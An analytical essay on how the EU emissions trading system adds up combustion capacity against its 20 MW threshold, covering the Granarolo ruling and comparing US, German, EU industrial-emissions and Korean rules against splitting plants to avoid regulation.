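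Clause 1 excludes installations used for "research, development and testing of new products and processes", but a company that fires up a new boiler to see whether it works is testing the boiler, not a new product or process. The boiler also emits the same carbon dioxide during a test as on any other day. A later starting point would also have given operators a reason to keep calling their plant unfinished.

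If a factory starts up one 12 MW boiler in March and adds a second in September, it is a 12 MW installation until September, and clause 3 does not apply retroactively to its emissions from the spring and summer. By contrast, if a law counts the total number of operations used to train a model, operations from March still count in September, even if the total only passes the threshold then.

### Exclusions for small emitters

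Article 27 is the broader exclusion, but it requires the country to put the installation under another measure, such as a national carbon tax, that cuts emissions by an equivalent amount.

| Exclusion | Who can qualify | What replaces the EU ETS | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Installations under 25,000 tonnes in each of three years and, if they burn fuel, under 35 MW | Measures with an equivalent effect | 25,000 tonnes or more in one year, or the end of the measures |
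| Article 27a, small emitters | Installations under 2,500 tonnes in each of three years | Simplified monitoring only | 2,500 tonnes or more in one year |
| Article 27a, backup units | Units that ran for at most 300 hours in each of three years | Simplified monitoring only | "The same conditions" as for small emitters |

Hospitals can also leave the EU ETS under Article 27 if they take equivalent measures, and the sentence that allows this sets no limit in tonnes. For every Article 27 exclusion, the member state must publish its plans and notify the Commission, which has time to object.

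These exclusions correct some of the errors that a capacity threshold causes. The sum in clause 3 identifies plants that could emit a lot, and the exclusions then let countries release those that don't. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work in much the same way, as a first filter with better evidence to follow. An operator that asks for an exclusion has already had to report its plant's emissions. If the sum misses a plant, however, its operator has reported nothing, and no later step brings the plant into the scheme.

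An installation must stay below the emissions limit for three years to qualify for exclusion from the system, and a single year at or above the limit ends the exclusion. If it was excluded under Article 27, it must then stay in the system for the rest of the five-year period. An operator whose emissions hover around 25,000 tonnes therefore can't move in and out at will.

The swap described earlier, replacing a 9 MW boiler with four small ones, also doesn't help an installation meet the limits in tonnes, because they apply to everything it emits from fossil fuel, including emissions from units under 3 MW. Article 27 doesn't specify whether those units count towards the 35 MW limit. The Commission's example plant is too big if they do, at 37 MW, but could qualify if they don't, at 21 MW. Clause 3 leaves small units out only when an authority decides on "inclusion in the EU ETS", and lawyers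 could argue either way about whether an exclusion is part of that decision.

Conversely, Article 24 allows countries, with the Commission's approval, to extend emissions trading to activities that Annex I doesn't list. A country that worried about small boilers could propose to cover them, for example by counting together all the boilers that feed one district heating network. It would have to show that it could monitor them reliably, and the Commission would consider the effect on competition.

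If an installation's capacity falls to 20 MW or less in 2027, its operator can choose to keep it in the EU ETS until the end of 2030 or the end of 2035. The reduction must come from a change to the production process made to cut emissions. Replacing a gas furnace with an electric one would qualify, but replacing one gas boiler with four smaller ones probably would not. In the boiler case, the operator wants to leave, and the authority cannot use the option to keep the installation in.

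### The 2026 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 17 July, would widen the emissions trading system. It would gradually include waste incineration, because burning municipal waste emits around 40 million tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year that operators do not yet pay for. *EU ETS*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, adds that the proposal would lower the size threshold for several types of ship from 5,000 to 400 gross tonnage and cover more flights to countries outside Europe.

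Of these changes, including waste incineration would affect the counting most directly. Clause 5 excludes only one kind of fuel-burning unit from an installation's permit, incinerators for municipal or hazardous waste. That exception would almost certainly have to change if their operators had to surrender allowances.

Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, as HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026) notes, and the EU institutions aim to reach agreement in the first quarter of 2027. Until a new directive takes effect, authorities will keep adding up boiler capacities under the current clauses, including the one that excludes units under 3 MW.

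## When part of a plant is sold to another company

A factory can sell one of its boilers to another company and keep using the steam. The boiler stays where it is and feeds the same pipe, but the new owner may also run it. Since 2009 the aggregation rule has covered every unit in an installation, no matter who runs it, so a sale should in principle not change the total.

The CJEU ruled on such a sale in April 2021, after an Italian dairy company sold a small power unit to the energy company E.ON. The dairy company won on almost every point, subject to an Italian court confirming the facts. The authentic text, Corte di giustizia dell'Unione europea's *Granarolo SpA contro Ministero dell'Ambiente* (2021), is in Italian, the language of the case. A Danish law report, *MRF 2021.90* (2021), prints the same judgment with a short summary.

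### The dairy and its power unit

Granarolo makes fresh milk and other dairy products. Its factory at Pasturago di Vernate has a thermal plant that provides heat for processing. The plant's rated thermal input is above 20 MW, so Granarolo held a greenhouse gas permit for it. Italy placed the plant under its monitoring regime for small emitters, which suggests that its emissions were modest by EU ETS standards.

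In 2013 Granarolo built a cogeneration unit on the same site. Cogeneration units produce both electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. Granarolo's unit had a rated thermal input below 20 MW, and the Italian committee that administers the trading system updated the company's permit to include it.

Granarolo sold the unit to E.ON in 2017. E.ON received the licences and paperwork needed to run it, along with rights over the land it stood on, and agreed to supply the factory with energy for twelve years at set prices. Granarolo kept some protections:

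- E.ON needed Granarolo's consent to carry out works on the unit.
- If E.ON delivered less than an agreed minimum, it had to pay the difference between the market cost of energy and the contract price.
- The energy became cheaper after ten and a half years.
- Granarolo could buy the unit back at any time.

Granarolo then asked the committee to take the unit's emissions off its permit. The committee refused in June 2018. Granarolo, with E.ON's support, challenged the refusal in the administrative court for Lazio, which referred the dispute to the CJEU.

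Suppose the thermal plant was 22 MW and the cogeneration unit 12 MW. The permit would have covered 34 MW before the sale and 22 MW after it. A 12 MW unit that burns natural gas and runs at half capacity on average emits about 10,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Allowances for those emissions would cost around €830,000 at the July 2026 price, and neither company would need them after the sale.

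### Italy's case against the sale

The Italian authorities argued that nobody can identify the operator of an installation before knowing what the installation is. The sale had not changed the equipment, and the unit still supplied the factory, so in their view the two were still one installation and needed one permit, even if a different company now ran part of it.

They also argued that Granarolo was still the unit's operator, because the contract left it with decisive economic power over how the unit worked.

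Their last argument was that the aggregation rule exists to prevent threshold splitting, in which operators divide their emission sources so finely that most small and medium-sized plants escape the system. The cogeneration unit was too small to need a permit by itself, and Granarolo would have fewer emissions to cover. If a company could achieve this by selling a unit to a buyer it still strongly influenced, it could use the sale to get around the rules.

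Granarolo replied that the factory and the unit could each work without the other. E.ON could sell electricity to the public grid, so the unit's emissions would stay the same even if the factory took less energy from it. It argued that a permit should go to the company that can control and monitor the emissions, which was now E.ON. The aggregation rule, it said, applied only to units within one installation, and the factory and the unit were separate installations.

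The Italian court asked whether the unit's exit from the system would breach the aggregation rule or would be a lawful result of how companies choose to organise themselves.

### Why the Court found two installations

The judges held that whether two units have a technical connection is a question of physical fact and cannot depend on the contract between seller and buyer. This part of the ruling helps against threshold splitting, because a company can't separate two connected boilers just by signing a sale agreement. The ruling also means that a long supply contract can't join two boilers that are physically independent.

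The cogeneration unit was below 20 MW, so it carried out no listed activity of its own. It could belong to an installation only together with the thermal plant, and only if it met the three conditions for an associated activity. Nobody disputed that it could affect emissions, since it burned fuel. The judges still had to decide whether it met the other two conditions, direct association and technical connection.

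In EPZ, the coal yard was directly associated with the power station because the station could not run without coal. In Granarolo, the judges held that the cogeneration unit had to operate for the purposes of the combustion in the thermal plant. Granarolo and the European Commission both said at the hearing that the unit served only food production, in which case it would fail that test. The unit and the thermal plant each served the dairy rather than each other.

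On the technical connection, the judges followed Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Court's independent adviser in the case, in requiring that the link contribute to the integrity of the thermal plant's overall technical process. An ordinary supply line was not enough, because industrial plants normally have some connection for their energy supply. The link had to be integrated into that process in a specific and distinctive way. The case file indicated that the factory, and in particular its thermal plant, could keep working if the cogeneration unit broke down or closed. The judges concluded that there were two installations, provided the Italian court confirmed this.

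The result may depend on what the factory makes. Dairy production is not a listed activity under the EU ETS, so the only listed activity the unit could be connected to was the burning of fuel in the thermal plant. Making ceramics in a large works is a listed activity, so a cogeneration unit that heats the works' dryers would serve a listed activity directly. The authority would still have to find a sufficient technical connection, but Granarolo's argument that the unit served only the factory's production would count in favour of a single installation.

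### Who operated the unit

The contract could not establish or rule out a technical connection, but it was relevant to who operated the unit. The directive defines an operator as the person who operates or controls an installation. National law may also include a person who holds decisive economic power over its technical functioning, and Italy's definition is similar.

The judges asked whether Granarolo still controlled how the unit ran and, therefore, how much it emitted. E.ON could run the unit harder and sell the extra electricity to the grid, or run it less and pay compensation if its deliveries fell below the minimum. Granarolo's right to that compensation did not give it decisive power over the unit. The summary in *MRF 2021.90* stresses that the supply contract did not entitle Granarolo to increase the unit's output.

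The price terms, the buy-back option and the right to approve works did not give Granarolo control either. The right to approve works is the least obvious case, since it could let Granarolo block a larger or cleaner replacement. But it would not let Granarolo decide how many hours the unit ran, which largely determines its emissions.

This seems a sensible way to decide who should pay. If Granarolo had remained the operator, E.ON could have run the unit day and night for the grid and left a dairy company to cover the emissions. Under a contract in which Granarolo bought the fuel, set the unit's hours every day and paid E.ON a fixed fee to staff it, Granarolo would probably have been the operator, because it would have controlled the emissions even though E.ON owned the unit.

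### The sum does not choose the operator

The judges answered Italy's objection about threshold splitting by holding that the aggregation rule is a method of calculating capacity within an installation, not a way to identify the operator. An authority therefore could not use the rule to make Granarolo responsible for a unit it no longer controlled, or to prevent the company from asking for a new permit.

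A unit can still count toward an installation's total capacity after it gets a new operator, because the directive allows an authority to issue a permit for all or part of an installation. If the thermal plant and the cogeneration unit had been one installation, the authority could have added their capacities together and given each company a permit for its own part. E.ON would then have paid for the emissions it controlled, and no emissions would have fallen outside the system. That solution was unavailable only because the Court thought there were two installations.

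The judgment is less clear about what happens if a sold unit remains part of the seller's installation. In one passage, the judges say that Granarolo was in any event no longer the operator and was therefore entitled to an updated permit. But their formal answer requires both that the unit and the thermal plant be separate installations and that the seller no longer operate the unit. The most workable reading is that a seller can stop being responsible for a unit it no longer controls, but the unit stays in the trading system under its new operator. The directive already requires the authority to put the new operator's name on the permit when an installation changes operator.

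The facts also limit the ruling. As the judges pointed out, Granarolo's thermal plant was above 20 MW without the cogeneration unit, so it stayed in the system after the sale and only the sold unit dropped out. With a 15 MW thermal plant and a 12 MW unit, the same finding of two installations would have taken all 27 MW out of the system. A national court could use this difference to avoid following Granarolo, but the argument would be weak. The judges' main reason was that the aggregation rule does not combine separate installations, and that reason applies whatever their size.

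### Does a single owner escape too?

If a contract can't change a technical connection, the 2017 sale can't have separated the cogeneration unit from the thermal plant. On the Court's view of the facts, the unit had apparently been a separate installation since 2013, when Granarolo itself owned and ran it. Its inclusion in Granarolo's permit doesn't prove otherwise, because one permit can cover several installations run by the same operator on the same site.

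Granarolo could therefore have argued for removing the unit without selling it. The Court did not decide that point, because its formal answer concerns an owner who has stopped being the operator. But the definition of an installation does not mention the operator, so there seems to be no reason for the physical test to be stricter for an owner who keeps both units.

Because the two units shared a site and an operator, the original 2003 rule would have counted them together until E.ON took over. Under the current rule, the sale should not affect the sum, but the units may never have belonged in the same sum.

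Granarolo makes the earlier conclusion about two 12 MW boilers on one factory's steam main less secure. It greatly weakens the argument that each boiler is directly associated with the other, because boilers that share a steam load do not normally operate for the purposes of each other's combustion.

The argument that the boilers together are the technical unit is stronger, because then neither boiler has to qualify as an associated activity. The judges in Granarolo did not examine that possibility and went straight to the conditions for associated activities. Clause 3 would also rarely apply if every boiler had to be indispensable to the next one, because boilers in an ordinary boiler house share the load and cover for each other during repairs.

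Two boilers in one building that share controls, fuel supply and feedwater therefore probably still count as 24 MW. But their owner now has a respectable argument that they don't, and it becomes stronger if the boilers are further apart or do different jobs. The operator of the data centre with twelve generators can now make a similar argument, because the common switchgear makes each generator dispensable.

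It is also unclear how well a factory has to cope without the unit. Suppose a factory needs 18 MW of fuel input on its busiest days and has two 12 MW boilers. If one fails on such a day, the factory can keep running at about two-thirds of its normal output. If that is enough to show that the boilers are separate, almost any pair will pass the test, but if the factory has to maintain full production, only an operator with plenty of spare capacity can pass. The judges referred only to the factory continuing to function, so an authority and an operator could reach opposite conclusions from the same maintenance records.

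Under a broad reading of Granarolo, an operator can split an installation and keep the pipe between its boilers and the backup steam it provides, as long as the plant could operate without them. The operator then pays little more than legal fees to split the installation, rather than the price of rebuilding the steam system.

The Court's later judgment in the Dresden case, from November 2021, does not resolve this. MRF lists the same three judges and Advocate General as in Granarolo. EDW's chillers used heat from its gas engines, but the engines could presumably have burned gas without them. On a strict reading of Granarolo, the chillers would probably not be directly associated with the engines. But the judges left open that the chillers could belong to the installation if they met the conditions in Article 3(e), which suggests that the strict reading may go too far.

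### The prohibition of abuse

The judges left one general safeguard in place. EU law prohibits fraud and the abuse of rights, so a company can't use a fraudulent or abusive transaction to claim a benefit under EU rules. This includes purely artificial arrangements with no economic reality whose sole aim is to gain an advantage.

The Italian text of the EU Court of Justice's judgment describes that advantage as a "tax" advantage, while the Danish text has "undue". The judges took the formula by analogy from an earlier case about value-added tax, which probably explains the Italian wording. They cannot have meant to limit the principle to taxes, since they went on to check for abuse in a dispute about emissions permits.

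They found no sign of abuse. Nothing in the file gave them reason to doubt that E.ON ran the unit as a genuine, independent business, and the Italian court had described the sale as a way to improve efficiency. An authority would struggle to prove abuse in a case like this, because a company that wants to avoid buying allowances may also have a good reason to let a specialist run its equipment.

Proving abuse might not change the sum. The prohibition can help to identify the real operator, since the obvious remedy for a sham sale is to ignore it and treat the seller as if it still ran the boiler. But if the seller's two boilers were already separate installations because they lacked a technical connection, they would remain separate, and their capacities would still not be added together.

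It also fits genuine changes to the equipment poorly. A factory might remove a useful steam pipe solely to split a 24 MW installation in two. The decision would be wasteful, but the pipe would really be gone, so it would be difficult to call the result purely artificial.

### Two boilers under new ownership

Suppose a factory has two 12 MW boilers that its national authority treats as one 24 MW installation. The factory's owner then transfers the boilers to other companies without changing the equipment.

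If the company puts each boiler into a different subsidiary, the total should still be 24 MW, because the pipes are the same and clause 3 does not depend on who owns the boilers. The authority only has to work out who needs a permit. If the parent company decides every morning which boiler to fire, it may be the operator of both. If each subsidiary runs its own boiler independently, each needs a permit for its part of the installation. The EU ETS therefore needs no special rule about affiliates in this case, whereas US air pollution law has a test for common control. The drawback is that the greenhouse and laundry boilers can't be counted together just because the same company owns them.

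A shell company shouldn't help the owner either. If it has no staff and the factory's engineers still run the boiler, the factory controls the boiler and remains its operator, so the authority doesn't have to prove abuse. The case is harder if the contract gives the shell company the right to choose the boiler's hours and buy its fuel, but the shell company never uses those rights. The authority would then need evidence of what happened in practice, such as who ordered the fuel and who bore the losses when the boiler stopped. The installation is still 24 MW whichever company is the operator.

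The most difficult case is a sale to an independent energy company that runs the boilers with its own staff and can sell heat to other customers. The energy company is clearly the new operator, and there is no sign of abuse. If the boilers still form one installation with the factory, both companies need permits. But the sale gives the factory's operator an opportunity to ask the authority to reconsider the boundary, and it can now cite Granarolo. The energy company may also install its own controls and fuel supply for ordinary business reasons, which would make the boilers look more independent.

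If the authority then accepts that there are two installations, both boilers leave the system, including the one the factory kept. Running at half capacity on natural gas, they would together emit about 21,000 tonnes a year, for which allowances would cost around €1.7 million at the July 2026 price. If the energy company bought and ran one such boiler at each of ten factories, it would operate 120 MW without needing a permit for any of them.

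## Other pollution rules against splitting, and evidence of avoidance

The energy company with a 12 MW boiler at each of ten factories needs no permit because the EU ETS adds up capacities only within one installation. Other lawmakers have applied thresholds to the total for neighbouring equipment that one company controls, for plants that could share a chimney, or for a whole company. None of these rules is stricter than the EU rule in every case, since each allows some splitting that the EU rule catches.

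### Common control in the United States

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, applies its strictest permit requirements to "major" sources. A new plant is generally major if it could emit at least 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry, and the threshold can be lower where the air is already bad. The developer of a major plant needs a permit before building and must meet stricter emission limits than a smaller plant would face. As with rated thermal input, the plant is classified by what it could do.

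The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats several activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under the control of the same person or of persons under common control. EPA (2018) set out this test in a letter to Pennsylvania's environment department. The test dates from 1980, after a federal court held that a source should match the "common sense notion of a plant".

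Two units count as separate sources if they fail any one of the conditions. The greenhouse boiler and the laundry boiler from earlier share a site and an owner, so they meet the conditions on location and control, but growing plants and washing clothes are different industries. The US test would therefore probably treat them separately, as the EU ETS does.

Support facilities are an exception. *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, quotes EPA's 1980 explanation that a main facility and its support facility form one source even if their industry codes differ. Earthjustice argues that a gas plant built only to power the data centre next door is such a support facility.

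Putting two neighbouring boilers into two subsidiaries doesn't help in the US either, because the law traces both back to the same parent.

### How near is "adjacent"?

Summit Petroleum ran a natural gas plant in Michigan, fed by wells spread over about 43 square miles. Justia's summary of the resulting case, *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012), puts the plant's own potential emissions at just under 100 tons a year. The operation therefore counted as a major source only if EPA could add emissions from some of the wells and flares. The nearest flare was about half a mile from the plant, and others were more than a mile away. EPA added the wells and flares, reasoning that the wells and the plant depended on each other.

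The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, overturned that decision in 2012. According to ELR's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the court held that EPA had undermined the plain meaning of "adjacent" by applying it to related activities at any distance. It sent the case back for EPA to decide whether the sites were close enough to be adjacent.

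In EPZ, the coal yard was 800 metres, or about half a mile, from the power station. The CJEU treated that distance as irrelevant and relied on the conveyor. In Summit, by contrast, the court held that the pipes between the wells and the plant could not make up for the distance.

The dissenting judge objected that drillers could now stay below the threshold by spacing out their wells, or just because someone else owned the land between them. This is a fair concern for gas wells, which are often far apart anyway. It matters less for boilers, because piping steam half a mile is expensive, so operators would rarely do it just to avoid a permit.

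The industry lawyers Bumpers and Williams (2013) noted in *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA* that EPA at first declined to follow the ruling in other parts of the country. Another appeals court struck down that policy in 2014. In 2016 EPA adopted a more definite rule for the oil and gas industry, which counts separate sites as adjacent if they are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment. For other industries, guidance from 2019 interprets "adjacent" by physical proximity alone. The law firm Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* describes that guidance as still in effect.

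### Influence is not control

EPA's 2018 letter concerned a landfill in Pennsylvania and a company, Meadowbrook, that planned to turn the landfill's gas into fuel. The two properties touched and the two businesses had the same industry code, so whether they counted as a single source of pollution depended on whether they were under common control.

Neither company owned any part of the other. The landfill would pipe its gas to Meadowbrook, which expected to buy all of it. If Meadowbrook couldn't take the gas, valves would divert it to the landfill's own flares, which could burn the full amount. Meadowbrook was also looking for other suppliers.

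In earlier cases EPA had sometimes found common control because one business depended on another and could influence how much it produced. EPA abandoned that reading in the letter. Control now means the power to dictate decisions by another company that affect whether air pollution rules apply or whether that company complies with them. Even a contract obliging one company to process everything another produces does not amount to control if the first company still decides how to run and expand its own plant. EPA concluded that Pennsylvania could treat the landfill and Meadowbrook as two sources.

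The main argument for the narrower reading is that treating the two as one source might have required a landfill manager to certify, at the risk of criminal liability, that Meadowbrook's equipment complied with the law, without any right to inspect it. The CJEU had a similar concern in Granarolo, where it tied the operator's duties to control over emissions.

In the EU ETS, control determines who needs the permit, but in principle the capacities are added together regardless of who controls them. In the US, control also determines whether emissions are added together. Suppose a factory has two engines that could each emit 70 tons a year, and the threshold for a major source is 100. With one owner, the engines are a major source of 140 tons. If the factory sells one engine to an independent company that runs it as it likes, they become two minor sources of 70 tons each, even if they share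 all their pipes.

NACAA (2018), the association of state and local air agencies, warned in a table of regulatory changes that the new reading might give companies an incentive to change how they arrange ownership and operation. EPA wrote that companies should not use the new reading to separate a source artificially, but the authorities still have to decide which separations are artificial. The letter doesn't bind states with their own approved permit programmes, so the answer can also vary across the country.

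### Splitting one project into several

A company can also divide a change over time. An existing major source generally needs a new major permit if a project would raise its emissions significantly, which for nitrogen oxides means by at least 40 tons a year. Suppose a factory plans a change that would add 60 tons a year, and applies for two permits of 30 tons each. Taken separately, each project falls below 40 tons at the first step of the test, so neither triggers the major permit. This is true even if the second step, which adds up five years of changes across the plant, would show a significant increase.

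EPA's answer is to combine changes that are "substantially related", either technically or economically. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) lists some signs of this:

- The company planned the changes together, for example in one engineering study.
- The changes affect equipment that works together.
- One change would lose much of its benefit without the other.

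If an operator installs a new burner and, a year later, the larger fan that the burner needs to reach full output, the two changes would very likely count as one project. Work on two production lines that make different products and share no equipment would normally count as separate projects.

EPA rejected a broader test based on a 1993 memorandum about a 3M research site in Minnesota. The memorandum suggested looking at the site's research projects together because they all served its "overall basic purpose". EPA worried that almost any two investments would pass this test, since a company makes both to earn a profit.

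EPA also considers timing, and presumes that changes are separate if their permits were approved at least three years apart. Evidence that the company always intended to build in phases can overcome the presumption. An operator could still wait three years, but going without the second half of its project for that long often costs more than a permit.

EPA issued the test in January 2009, suspended it a month later, proposed to revoke it in 2010 and finally put it into effect in November 2018. It remains an interpretation of older rules, and states may keep their own.

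Operators sometimes want to combine projects rather than split them. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a rule that lets a company count a project's emission reductions at the first step. If the factory could include the closure of an old unit emitting 25 tons, its 60-ton increase would become 35 tons and fall below the limit. A test of what belongs together therefore has to prevent improper combining as well as improper splitting. The EU ETS sum doesn't have this problem, because a boiler's capacity is never negative and so including another boiler can't lower the total.

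### The data centres in San Antonio

Three environmental groups are trying to apply these rules to two data centre campuses in San Antonio, Texas. The projects include 151 backup diesel generators and two gas-fired power plants with 423 MW of capacity. TPR's *Environmental groups threaten Clean Air Act lawsuit over San Antonio data centers* (2026) reports that the developers, Vantage and VoltaGrid, obtained four minor-source authorisations from the state in 2024 and 2025. The groups argue that the developers should have treated the interconnected equipment as major sources. Vantage has said it worked with regulators throughout and is committed to complying with the law.

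All three parts of the source test could matter here. Vantage and VoltaGrid are different companies, so a court may have to decide whether one can dictate how the other runs its equipment. Generating electricity and storing data are different industries, so the groups may also need the exception for support facilities. The two campuses have different addresses, so combining them is harder than combining the equipment within each.

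The dispute must be about more than the division into four permits. The groups put potential nitrogen oxide emissions at about 5,600 tons a year, an average of 1,400 tons per permit, which is far above any major-source threshold. The companies must therefore have calculated a much lower figure, perhaps because they relied on pollution controls or limits on operating hours. *Islanded, But Not Unregulated Or Unchallenged*, a legal analysis published by Mondaq in 2026, advises developers to check whether such limits are enforceable in practice. Apollo Tyres raised much the same question in the EU.

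The groups sued on 21 September (Environmental Integrity Project, *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio*, 2026). In November the developers replied that private groups cannot constitutionally enforce the Clean Air Act in this way (Mehta, *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*, 2026). If the court agrees, it may never rule on aggregation.

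The National Law Review's survey of changes in 2025 and 2026 lists no change to the tests for common control, adjacency or related projects. But from 26 October 2026, nobody can use a plant's later operating permit to reopen the decision that it needed only a minor construction permit, provided the public had a chance to comment on that decision and challenge it in court. Opponents will therefore have fewer opportunities to object if a developer gets a minor permit by splitting a project.

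### A chimney the plants could have shared

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive takes a different approach to large combustion plants, which must meet special emission limits once their rated thermal input reaches 50 MW. Under Article 29, the authority adds together plants that discharge their waste gases through a common chimney. For plants with permits dating from July 1987 or later, it also adds those that *could* share one, "taking technical and economic factors into account".

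Suppose an operator installs three 20 MW boilers side by side, each with its own chimney. If one chimney could reasonably have served all three, they count as a single 60 MW plant. The operator can't avoid this by building extra chimneys, because the test is whether a shared chimney was feasible.

The same idea would remove much of the uncertainty that Granarolo created. Whether a factory can keep running without one of its boilers doesn't affect whether two boilers could share a chimney, so an operator can't separate them by making each one dispensable. Selling one wouldn't separate them either, because Article 29 doesn't require the plants to have the same operator.

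But the common-stack test also has gaps. It doesn't combine boilers at opposite ends of a large site, even if they feed the same steam main, because they could not reasonably share a chimney. Article 29 also leaves out every plant below 15 MW, so five 12 MW boilers count as zero even if they all use one chimney. The EU ETS has the same weakness, but with a much lower cutoff of 3 MW. A separate directive for medium-sized plants fills part of the gap in Article 29 by applying the common-stack test to new plants of 1 MW or more.

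The word "could" also makes the rule less certain. An engineer can check on site whether two boilers share a pipe, but has to estimate whether a shared chimney would have been practical and affordable. The operator will usually know more about that than the authority, and has a reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

Germany's rule depends on actual connections between plants but requires less connection than the EU ETS does. Its permit regulation treats several plants of the same kind as a joint installation (*gemeinsame Anlage*) if they are closely linked in space and operation and together reach the relevant threshold. They must be on the same business premises, be connected to shared operating equipment, and serve a comparable technical purpose. The pollution permit threshold for ordinary gas boilers is 20 MW.

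The result for the greenhouse and the laundry is different here if their boilers draw on one fuel tank. Both boilers make heat on the same premises, and the tank is arguably shared operating equipment, so they would probably form a joint installation of 24 MW. Neither has to be a step in the other's process. The owner could avoid this by buying a second tank, which would cost far less than giving up a shared steam system. A second tank would make no difference under Article 29.

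For pig and poultry farms, a 2024 reform of the Industrial Emissions Directive goes further by covering relations between companies. An authority can treat farms that are close together as one unit if they have the same operator, or if their operators have an economic or legal relationship. A farmer who moves half the pigs into a relative's company next door could therefore still be over the threshold. On a broad reading, two unrelated neighbours might also have an economic relationship if they have contracts with the same feed supplier. The European Commission is to publish guidelines on when several farms count as one unit.

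### Korea's company threshold

South Korea started its emissions trading system in 2015 with two thresholds. A company is covered if its average emissions over three years reach 125,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or if any one of its sites reaches 25,000 tonnes.

This would catch some of the splitting that the energy company in the last section could do. Each of its 12 MW boilers emits about 10,600 tonnes a year at half capacity, so no single site comes near 25,000 tonnes. With ten boilers the company emits about 106,000 tonnes and is still not covered, but with twelve it emits about 127,000 tonnes and is covered, even if the boilers are hundreds of kilometres apart.

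The company threshold is five times the site threshold, which limits how many small operators it covers but also lets some companies avoid coverage by splitting their emissions across sites. A company with four sites of 24,000 tonnes each emits 96,000 tonnes and falls below both thresholds, while a company with one site of 25,000 tonnes is covered.

A threshold for companies also depends heavily on what counts as a company. If the law counted each subsidiary separately, the energy company could put six boilers into each of two subsidiaries and report about 64,000 tonnes for each. Onji found Japanese firms apparently splitting in a similar way under value-added tax. The remedy is to count affiliates together, but the authority then has to trace ownership, and it still cannot add up boilers that belong to unrelated companies on one site. The EU ETS can easily add those up when the boilers are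 technically connected.

### Do plants cluster below the line?

No published study appears to test directly whether operators divide plants to escape the EU ETS aggregation rule. The closest work is about other questions or other thresholds.

In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024), Jonathan Colmer, Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls and Ulrich Wagner compared French manufacturers inside the EU ETS with similar firms outside it. They estimated that the system led regulated firms to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 14 to 16%, and found no evidence that these firms had outsourced production to unregulated ones. If factories had often sold their boilers and bought back the steam, these data might have shown some sign of it, so the result is mild evidence against splitting on a large scale. But the study covers the system's early years, long before Granarolo, when allowances were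 much cheaper. A factory that split off its boilers before the system began would also have looked like an ordinary unregulated firm in the data.

From 2010, US plants that emitted 25,000 tonnes or more of greenhouse gases a year generally had to report their emissions. The accounting researcher Sorabh Tomar estimated in 2023 that plants cut their emissions by 7.9% after having to disclose them. This makes avoidance harder to detect, because a plant that cut its emissions from 26,000 tonnes to about 23,900 would end up just below the threshold through a real reduction. Plants already reporting also had little incentive to stay below 25,000 tonnes, because they normally had to go on reporting for five years after dropping under it, or for three if they stayed under 15,000.

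The evidence of avoidance is better for American hog farms. In a 2011 article on size-based environmental regulation, the agricultural economists Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key found signs that farms adjusted their size to avoid federal water pollution rules, which become stricter at 2,500 hogs weighing 55 pounds (25 kg) or more. Those rules count two farms as one if they have a common owner and either adjoin or share a waste disposal system. Such a rule can stop a farmer from avoiding the stricter requirements by dividing 3,000 hogs between two neighbouring barns, but not by keeping only 2,400.

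Solar developers in England responded the same way to a limit measured in megawatts. Projects above 50 MW used to need consent from national government, and many developers proposed farms of 49.9 MW. The government accepted that the limit was distorting the size of projects and raised it to 100 MW at the end of 2025. Again, most of these developers probably did build smaller farms, but a count of 49.9 MW projects can't distinguish them from developers who built two farms next to each other.

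Most of the evidence on splitting itself comes from lawsuits and journalism. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) found that dozens of Texas data centres had obtained minor air permits and several had then sought much larger expansions. The developers of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene had built 10 gas turbines and 62 backup generators and wanted to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that one permit should have covered all of it.

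He may well be right about Abilene, since EPA says a company may not split what is really a single project across several minor permits to avoid a major one. But developers also build data centres in stages because customers and money arrive in stages. Floodlight chose cases that looked suspicious and didn't compare them with other large projects, so we can't tell from its reporting how common deliberate splitting is.

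### Data for a direct test

The EU's public record of emissions trading is a poor place to look for splitting because it lists only the installations in the system, so a factory that stayed out of the system by dividing its boilers doesn't appear. To find splitting, a researcher would need a list of individual boilers, engines and turbines above and below 20 MW, with their ratings, locations, operators and starting dates.

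Such lists now partly exist. The directive on medium-sized combustion plants requires national authorities to keep public registers of plants from 1 to 50 MW, and existing plants above 5 MW needed a permit or registration by 2024. The registers are less useful for this purpose because they may show several new boilers as one plant if those boilers could share a chimney, and because they omit units below 1 MW.

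With these data, the simplest test would be to plot the total capacity of each permit and look for an unusually large number of permits just below 20 MW. As with the solar farms, this would not distinguish smaller plants from divided ones. A more informative test would be to add up the capacity of all the boilers on each site, find the sites above 20 MW that have no EU ETS permit, and check how many have several operators or are said to contain several installations. Counting units just below 3 MW would show whether operators have been replacing larger boilers with small ones.

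Granarolo offers a way to get closer to cause and effect. After April 2021, a site with two 12 MW boilers had a better argument for leaving the system, while a site with one 24 MW boiler had no second unit to separate. Let M be the yearly share of two-boiler sites that leave and O the share of one-boiler sites. The estimated effect of the ruling is

(M after − M before) − (O after − O before).

If M rose from 2% to 6% while O rose from 2% to 3%, the effect would be three percentage points. Subtracting the change at one-boiler sites removes influences common to both groups, such as the 2022 jump in gas prices. It wouldn't correct for one group being able to replace a boiler with an electric one more easily than the other, so the researcher would have to leave out sites whose capacity had really fallen.

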